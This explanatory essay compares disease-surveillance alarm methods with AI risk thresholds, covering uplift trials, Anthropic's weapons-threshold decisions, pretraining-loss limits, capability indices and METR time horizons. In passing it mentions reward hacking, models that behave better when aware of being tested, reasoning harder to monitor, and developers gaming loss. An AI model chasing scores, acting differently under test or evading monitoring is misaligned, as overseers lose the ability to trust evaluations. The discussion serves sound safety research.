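More skilled users might have done better. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and participants often failed to get correct genetic sequences from the models. But people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

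Whether this counts as weak elicitation depends on the threat. If the threat is a beginner acting alone, the trial should measure the beginner's clumsiness with the model too. For an attacker with expert help or specialised software, the trial probably understates what the same models could do. The researchers warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are also now more than a year old.

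### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Before September 2026, the company had placed several models at CB-1 but none at CB-2. That month, it kept Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1.

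In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Anthropic's results. Participants used the model in two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

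The evidence against CB-2 was about quality. No submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overrated the novelty of minor changes to existing work and cited research that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas and details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, since such a modest improvement was unlikely to have put the model over the threshold. But Mowshowitz expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, causing a sudden jump, and was not convinced that this kind of testing would catch it in advance. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have triggered the threshold.

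The doubt is reasonable, because the negative finding depends on particular weaknesses. If poor judgement is the main thing holding the model back, fixing it could raise feasibility scores quickly, even after several generations of slow improvement. Even without a new model, better tools could raise the score after the test. The teams reported significant problems with the products and tools through which they used Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic said these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's own ability.

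A developer could look for such a jump by helping the model with its known weaknesses. For example, an expert could choose the most promising idea and leave the rest to the model. If feasibility rose sharply, the developer would know that the model lacked only one skill needed for a much higher score.

Anthropic does not rely on the negative finding alone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable, which is open to all users, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic thought that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, even though it was below the CB-2 threshold.

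### No cases or no report

Some surveillance systems ask clinics to report every week, even when they have seen no cases. This practice, called zero reporting, lets the health agency distinguish a clinic with no cases from one that forgot to report or lost its connection. If the agency counted missing reports as zeros, a breakdown in reporting would look like a drop in cases.

Anthropic made a small version of this mistake in its February 2026 risk report. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating scientific research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

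In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that five employees had at first chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and decided that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a negative. METR classed this as a significant issue and wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the report.

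Hong and colleagues also counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as negatives, as if they had tried and not finished. But they disclosed this, did the same for both groups, and published separate results for the 128 participants who attended regularly. Among those 128, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%).

Anthropic's survey would have ruled out little even with 16 complete answers, because its lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

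The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic went back only to employees whose answers suggested higher risk. Rechecking only the positive results of a medical test can remove false positives but can't find false negatives. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but warned that the process could bias the answers downwards. Anthropic could have checked for false negatives by also questioning some employees who had given the lowest answer.

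METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. This lack of reports is fairly strong evidence, because many people were using the model and would probably have noticed and publicised such a change. It would be much weaker evidence that nobody was using a model to build weapons, since anyone doing so would try to keep it secret.

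## Choosing which signal to watch

An infection leaves traces in several places at different times. Infected people shed virus into the sewers, often before they feel ill. Some of them go to an emergency department, laboratories confirm some of those cases days later, and some patients die, usually weeks after catching the infection. The early traces give more warning but are harder to interpret. Many viruses cause a cough, and nobody can reliably estimate the number of sick people from the amount of virus in sewage. A positive laboratory test leaves much less doubt, but by the time it arrives the outbreak has had longer to spread.

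### How much warning, and how many false alarms

How much warning sewage gives depends on what it is compared with. In the spring of 2020 Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus's genetic material in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut. The sludge ran six to eight days ahead of positive tests counted by the day they were reported, and one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. But it was at most two days ahead of positive tests counted by the day of the swab. Faster reporting would therefore have removed most of the lead over testing.

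*Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* (Gerbier-Colomban, Potinet-Pagliaroli and Metzger, 2014) measured alarm timing and false alarms at a hospital group in Lyon. The study applied 54 alarm rules to three daily counts from emergency department records between June 2007 and March 2011: patients diagnosed with flu, patients admitted with any respiratory syndrome, and patients admitted with flu. It then compared the alarms with the regional flu outbreak dates that the authorities had set from family doctors' reports.

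The table shows some of the rules that caught every outbreak. The last column is out of 1,094 days without an outbreak.

| Daily count | Rule | Average timing of the alarm | Specificity | Days of false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu diagnoses | Earliest | 32.3 days early | 84.3% | 172 |
| Flu diagnoses | Best balance | 0.5 days late | 87.7% | 135 |
| Flu diagnoses | Most specific | 9.8 days late | 93.2% | 74 |
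| Respiratory admissions | Earliest | 58.3 days early | 25.3% | 817 |
| Respiratory admissions | Most specific | 5.5 days late | 92.9% | 78 |

For flu diagnoses, the most specific rule produced less than half as many days of false alarm as the earliest rule, but its warning came six weeks later. Flu admissions, the narrowest of the three counts, did worst. No rule based on them detected more than half of the outbreaks, probably because the hospital rarely admitted more than four flu patients a week, even in an ordinary flu season.

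The 58-day lead makes the rule look better than it is. The rule raised an alarm on three out of four days without an outbreak, so it was often already sounding when one began, and the researchers counted any alarm that continued into an outbreak as early. They also compared 54 rules using records from only four winters, so the best rule's result may be partly due to luck.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched a flu signal that seemed both early and accurate. People who feel ill often search for their symptoms before they see a doctor. Google's engineers, working with the CDC, went through 50 million common searches and kept the 45 whose popularity had best matched the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. They reported in *Nature* in 2009 that their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with official figures they had not used to build the model. Their estimates were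 ready within about a day, while the CDC's took one to two weeks.

The model largely missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in the spring of 2009. After Google revised it, it began to overestimate. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Simply projecting the CDC's older figures forward gave a smaller average error, 0.31 percentage points compared with Google's 0.49. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

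Lazer and colleagues gave two main explanations. With 50 million searches and only 1,152 data points to match, some searches were bound to fit by chance. The engineers had already needed to remove seasonal searches about high school basketball. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed. Fear of flu may also have changed what people searched for. Gerbier-Colomban and colleagues found that searches in the Lyon region normally tracked doctors' reports closely but rose more sharply than consultations during the 2009 pandemic.

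Google was still counting searches correctly, but the link between searches and illness had changed. Lawmakers have used training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, as a rough guide to the model's capability, and that link has changed too. California and New York set a threshold of 10^26 operations in their AI safety laws. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less than that.

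### Ranking the AI signals

AI developers have a similar choice between early and late signals. Nobody appears to have measured the lead times or error rates of these signals, so the order in this table is inferred from when each one becomes available.

| Signal | When it is available | Link to the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss: how well a raw model predicts text | Before later training begins | Very indirect | Misses what later training adds |
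| Capability index: one score from many benchmarks | Soon after training | Indirect | Can hide a narrow dangerous skill |
| Task suite: a set of realistic jobs | Soon after training | Closer, if the jobs resemble the threat | Models outgrow it |
| Staff survey | After staff have worked with the model | Depends on the question | Few people, subjective answers |
| Human uplift trial: people attempt a task with and without the model | Weeks or months later | Close | Slow and expensive |
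| Incident reports | Usually after release | Record the harm itself | Too late to prevent the first harm |

Task suites are probably the most useful of these signals for a specific tripwire, because testers can design the tasks around it. But testers have to keep making harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

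A human uplift trial comes closer to measuring whether a model helps a person do harm, but it is too slow to serve as the first alarm. Hong and colleagues published the results of their 2025 trial in February 2026, when newer models were already available.

A developer can also watch its own operations for signs that AI research is being automated. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of its AI research and development done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. It published its own figures and planned to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. A rising share of research done by AI is much closer to that tripwire than a benchmark score is. But that share depends on how a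 company uses its models as well as what they can do, so it could rise simply because managers told staff to delegate more.

### How a capability index is fitted

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. On MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the practical ceiling is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A capability index puts models from different years on the same scale by linking old and new benchmarks.

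The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and its slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

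Epoch AI starts with only the scores. It estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing values that make the observed scores likely. Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark show how much harder the new one is. The scores alone can't fix the scale, since adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to these two.

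A benchmark is informative only about models whose capability is close to its difficulty. By the formula, a rise from 50% to 51% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3 points. One lucky answer from a model scoring near 100% could therefore shift its capability estimate a lot. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

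A more basic limitation for capability alarms is that the index measures general ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained to design proteins, for example, might be dangerous even if its ECI is unremarkable.

Anthropic has its own version of ECI, called AECI, which it also uses to measure whether progress is speeding up. The online reference entry *Epoch AI* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

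### The case for limiting pretraining loss

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. It comes before the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. The developer takes text the model has not seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

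OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published these figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use loss to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which involves reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

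Pachocki had good reasons for choosing loss. It summarises broad ability in one number, is slower to hit a ceiling than ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. It largely avoids the elicitation problem, because measuring how well a raw model predicts text requires no clever prompts or tools.

Recent data also support watching pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November, so at the recent pace it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

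Pachocki did not know what those capabilities would be. Developers might therefore be able to tell from loss that a change is coming, but not whether it involves weapons, cyberattacks or something harmless, much as a rise of virus in sewage does not show how many people will need a hospital bed.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set limits: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and such limits could push them towards riskier training.

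The evidence for the first is strong. The table combines the loss and AECI figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, with the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134.1 |
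| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet the last scored about ten points higher than the first. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Epoch AI's figures show the same pattern, and its 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3) and o3 (143.9 to 148.9) do not overlap. The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet is less certain because the later model's interval runs from 129.0 to 139.1.

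In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On the public index, however, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. Before GPT-5.2 came out, Caputo had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws built around pretraining might not suit models that improved by reasoning for longer.

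The losses of the two companies' models can't be compared directly. Each company uses its own test text, and Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be hard.

Manipulation is harder to fix. Google Flu Trends failed although nobody was trying to manipulate it, whereas a developer close to a loss limit would have a reason to make its loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer could do this without weakening the finished product, by changing the last phase of pretraining or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. The developer could lower its score on a capability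 index only by selling a worse model or lying about the results. Davidmanheim thought loss was still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotaged it on a particular dataset. An outside evaluator could make such sabotage harder by choosing the test text in secret.

Kaplan's remaining argument has the weakest evidence. He argues that developers who could not improve pretraining might apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, and faulty rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Anthropic gave four models the same later training and found that those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour, and Kaplan called the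 evidence preliminary. The comparison also did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so it did not directly test the effect of the heavier reinforcement learning that a limit on pretraining might encourage.

However, Kaplan acknowledged OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan thought better monitoring models could compensate, but nobody has shown that they will improve fast enough.

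Both positions combine loss with other signals. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wanted to keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. The figures support this combination. Loss did not reflect most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, so a limit based on it alone would be unsafe. But it has moved quickly since early 2026 and is available sooner than any of the other signals.

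### What it costs to combine signals

Health agencies rarely rely on one source. After France's national public health agency announced the 2014/15 flu epidemic too late for many hospitals to prepare, it built a tool that applied three detection methods to data from emergency departments, emergency doctors and a network of family doctors. Camille Pelat and colleagues described the tool in *Eurosurveillance* in 2017. The agency also added a "pre-epidemic" alert level to warn hospitals before it was ready to declare an epidemic. When Brittany became the first region to reach the full alert in January 2016, 11 others were at the pre-epidemic level.

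The number of false alarms depends on how many signals have to agree. Suppose three signals each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One signal used alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 14% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

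Requiring two of the three signals does better on both measures than using one alone, but it delays the alarm until the second signal appears. An AI developer could use two alarm levels, as the French agency does. A sharp fall in loss would bring forward expensive tests, while stronger evidence, such as a task suite and an expert review that agree, would trigger the full safeguards.

As with repeated tests, agreement between signals is weaker evidence when they share a flaw, such as leaked benchmark answers in the training data. Suppose such a flaw affects 2% of harmless models and sets off all three signals at once, while each signal's overall false alarm rate stays at 5%. The two-of-three rule would give false alarms for 2.3% of harmless models instead of 0.7%. Requiring all three signals to agree would still leave the rate at 2% or higher.

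Lazer and colleagues found that combining sources with different errors made flu estimates more accurate. When they added Google's search-based estimates to the projection from older CDC figures, the average error fell from 0.31 percentage points to 0.23. The searches were a poor substitute for doctors' reports, but they contained recent information that the reports lacked.

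## Baselines that move

Health agencies build the baseline for each signal from past data, and how they build it affects which outbreaks they notice. AI developers also judge new results against old ones, but the models, tests and people they compare with keep changing.

### Serfling's seasonal curve

In 1963 Robert Serfling of the CDC published a way to estimate how many people flu epidemics killed. Death certificates often leave flu out, so Serfling looked for weeks in which deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 108 American cities rose above the number expected. The expected number came from a regression:

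expected deaths in week t = a + bt + c × sin(2πt/52) + d × cos(2πt/52)

The first two terms form a straight line, which captures slow changes such as population growth. The sine and cosine terms together form a wave that repeats every 52 weeks, and c and d determine how high it rises and when it peaks. Analysts fit the equation only to weeks without an epidemic, then set the alarm threshold a fixed distance above the curve. They often use 1.64 standard deviations, so about 5% of ordinary weeks should exceed the threshold. If the curve predicts 800 deaths and the standard deviation is 40, the threshold is 866.

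Someone has to decide which past weeks were free of epidemics. An analyst can do that for one disease, but an agency that tracks thousands of organisms needs a method that runs without supervision.

### The Farrington algorithm

Paddy Farrington and colleagues introduced such a method for England and Wales in 1996, as *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* recounts, for reports reaching the national Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre. It compared the current week with 35 past weeks, made up of the same week in each of the previous five years and the three weeks on either side of it.

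Angela Noufaily, Farrington and others revised the algorithm in 2013 so that it could learn from nearly all of the previous five years. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* sets out the version that the UK Health Security Agency runs. It begins with an equation for the expected count:

log(expected count) = θ + βt + δ

Here θ is the starting level, β is the trend and δ adjusts for the time of year, with the year divided into ten parts. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the count, the trend is a percentage change in the count. A β of 0.002 a week means growth of about 11% a year.

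The algorithm then estimates how much the count normally varies. The simplest model of counts, the Poisson distribution, has a variance equal to its mean, so an expected count of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. Real counts usually vary more, because people infect their families or eat the same contaminated food. Statisticians call such counts overdispersed. The algorithm therefore multiplies the Poisson variance by a factor φ, which it estimates from the data. If φ is 4, the standard deviation is 20.

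The alarm threshold, U, is the count that only 0.5% of ordinary weeks should exceed. For an expected count of 100, that is about 127 under the Poisson model but about 158 if φ is 4. An agency that ignored the extra variation would therefore raise a false alarm over an unremarkable 140 cases. The algorithm turns each week's count into an exceedance score:

exceedance score = (observed count − expected count) / (U − expected count)

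A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. With φ at 4, 140 cases score 0.7 and 170 score 1.2. The score puts common and rare diseases on the same scale. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* explains that flagged diseases go into a list ordered by score, so investigators can start at the top.

### How an old outbreak hides a new one

A past outbreak that stays in the baseline raises both the expected count and the apparent variation. Suppose an agency has counts for the same week in five past years and sets its threshold at the mean plus two standard deviations. The table shows what happens if the middle year had an outbreak of 40 cases instead of a normal 10.

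| Past counts | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11, 10, 12, 8 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| 9, 11, 40, 12, 8 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 43.0 |
| 9, 11, 40, 12, 8, with the 40 given 1/25 of the normal weight | 10.3 | 3.4 | 17.0 |

If 30 people fall ill this year, the count easily exceeds the threshold set from the clean baseline but stays below the one set from the contaminated baseline. Even a repeat of the 40-case outbreak would go unnoticed there. With five past values and this rule, an outbreak of any size in the baseline keeps a later one of the same size from raising the alarm.

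The Farrington algorithm deals with this by fitting the model twice. After the first fit, it calculates each past week's residual, a standardised measure of how far the count was from the expected value. If the residual is above 2.58, the algorithm divides that week's weight by the square of the residual and fits the model again. A residual of 5 produces the weight of 1/25 in the last row, where the threshold falls to 17 and 30 cases would raise an alarm. (With only five values no residual could get that high, because the outbreak inflates the variation used to judge it. The real algorithm has years of weekly counts.)

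The 1996 version reduced the weight of every week with a residual above 1. This included many busy but ordinary weeks, so the thresholds were too low and the agency got too many false alarms. The revision also leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline, so that the early weeks of a slowly growing outbreak do not raise the threshold for detecting it.

### False alarms by season

Even with a clean baseline, an alarm can be reliable in one season and unreliable in another. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* (Wieland, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) tested five standard methods, including Serfling's, on 12 years of visits to a children's emergency department. The hospital saw an average of 21 children a day with respiratory complaints, but the daily number ranged from 2 to 78. The researchers trained the methods on the first six years of data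 and tested them on the last six.

They set each method to an average specificity of 85%, or about one false alarm a week. Four of the five methods gave fewer false alarms in June and July and more in winter, because they added the same margin to the expected count all year, although the number of visits varied much more in winter. Serfling's method also gave more false alarms in May, when visits rose in the allergy season, because its smooth yearly wave could not fit the rise.

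The four methods also caught more of the simulated outbreaks in winter, when the background was noisiest, but only because their winter thresholds were too low, which raised more false alarms as well. A doctor who knew only the average specificity would have trusted alarms too much in winter and too little in summer.

Wieland and colleagues fixed this by predicting each day's variation as well as its count, and setting the margin in proportion to that variation. They then found no sign that specificity depended on the weekday, month or year. At a specificity of about 97%, their method detected 58% of simulated week-long outbreaks of five extra patients a day, compared with 36% to 42% for the four methods with a fixed margin.

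Their method still needed training data without the kind of outbreak it was meant to detect. The hospital's records included ordinary flu seasons, so the researchers thought the method could detect an anthrax attack or an unusually large flu epidemic, but not the yearly flu. By the same logic, a developer that builds its baseline from models with a dangerous ability cannot expect that ability to stand out in the next model.

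### When the definition of a case changes

On 12 February 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei reported 14,840 new cases of COVID-19, about nine times as many as the day before. The jump came from a change in how cases were counted, not from a sudden acceleration of the epidemic. Laboratories could not test everyone, so officials had begun to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans. These made up 13,332 of the new cases. The other 1,508 had positive laboratory tests, slightly fewer than the 1,638 reported a day earlier.

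Analysts could see this because Hubei published the two kinds of case separately. Earlier changes to the national definition were harder to correct for. Tim Tsang and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2020 that three successive changes multiplied the share of infections that officials counted by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2. Much of the epidemic's apparent early growth therefore came from broader definitions. They estimated that with enough tests and the broadest definition throughout, China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February instead of 55,508.

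An agency can repair a break like this by counting the same patients under both definitions for a while. It can then rescale the old series, or at least mark where the new one begins.

### Comparing a model with those already available

Many AI thresholds depend on a model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what attackers can already get. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks. To meet Amazon's 2025 threshold, for example, a model had to give moderately skilled attackers material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

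This comparison makes practical sense because, if criminals can get the same help from a free model, withholding a new one prevents little crime and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do.

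The objection is that "other tools" include last year's models, so the baseline rises with every release. The developer Magic set its threshold at a model that cuts at least tenfold what it costs an expert attacker to find new software vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, the threshold gives no date for the original cost. Suppose that five models in a row each cut the cost by 37%. Together they cut it tenfold, although none comes near that when compared with the model before it.

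Including a dangerous model among the comparators raises the baseline, just as leaving an outbreak in the historical data does in disease surveillance. After one careless release, every later developer can truthfully claim that its own model adds little. Attackers could therefore become far more capable than they were at the start without any developer having to raise an alarm.

Anthropic's policy guards against a moving baseline in CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives one example of what "otherwise" might mean, which is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. On that reading, help from every later model counts towards the threshold, whichever company released it. Similarly, the baseline for Anthropic's threshold on AI-accelerated research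 is progress made without significant help from AI.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because the alarm may never stop once public models have passed it. A permanent alarm is reasonable if the response is to filter dangerous requests, since the danger is permanent too. But if the response is to withhold the model, a developer acting alone may give up a great deal and protect nobody. The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions, because marginal risk measures what one developer's decision would change, while a fixed baseline measures how dangerous the world has become.

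The 2023 baseline will also become harder to test against, because few experts will remember how long their work took without newer models and companies retire old ones. Researchers can instead measure the gain from one model to the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

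In principle, a developer could multiply such steps together. If an earlier trial had found that people worked 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as with a 2023 model, they would work 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5 as with the 2023 model. But the errors would also accumulate, and the calculation works only if the trials use similar people and tasks. Someone must also run each trial while the older model is still available.

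### Tests that wear out

METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. To estimate this, METR needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail.

By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its time horizon might have been barely longer than the older model's or more than ten times as long. A developer with an alarm threshold anywhere in that range could not have said with confidence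 whether the model had crossed it. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

As at the children's hospital in winter, the measurement becomes noisier just when it is most needed, so a fixed threshold has a different error rate for each generation of models. An alarm rule could allow for this by using the confidence interval as well as the central estimate. A cautious developer might investigate as soon as the upper end of the interval passes the threshold, though a saturated test would then set off the alarm almost every time.

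Evaluators usually replace a test that is no longer useful, which breaks the series of results. They can reconnect it by running the new test on old models, much as epidemiologists can count patients under both the old and new case definitions. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models for which it had published estimates, and the results mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. Some of the other models were no longer available to the public, while others, such as GPT-2, would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Medical laboratories keep frozen blood samples so that they can try new tests on them. AI developers could likewise preserve old models, together with the software needed to run them.

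In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published a further update, with tasks that would take people much longer and others that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful.

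In the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. Either way, a developer that counted only useful designs would have seen zero both times and missed the improvement.

Open-ended tasks should stay useful for longer, but they are harder to score. Research ideas can't be checked automatically, as programs can, so people have to judge them. Their standards may rise as they get used to better work, which would make an improving model appear not to improve. METR could test for this by blind-grading last year's answers alongside this year's. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

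Even on tasks a computer can score, the scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An alarm for unusually fast progress could have gone off as models passed through the easy stretch, because its baseline had the wrong shape. Serfling's method gave false alarms in May for much the same reason.

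### People and their tools

A threshold can also move when nobody has changed the model, the test or the policy. Meta's 2025 framework, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets a threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "current popular" software for significantly less than the black market charges. If defenders use AI to fix the easy flaws, current software becomes harder to attack, and a model needs more ability to reach the threshold. That may be welcome, since the same model is less dangerous in a better-defended world. If criminals use AI to cut their prices, the rising baseline is a problem again, because attacks have become cheaper but a new model has to be cheaper still to reach the threshold.

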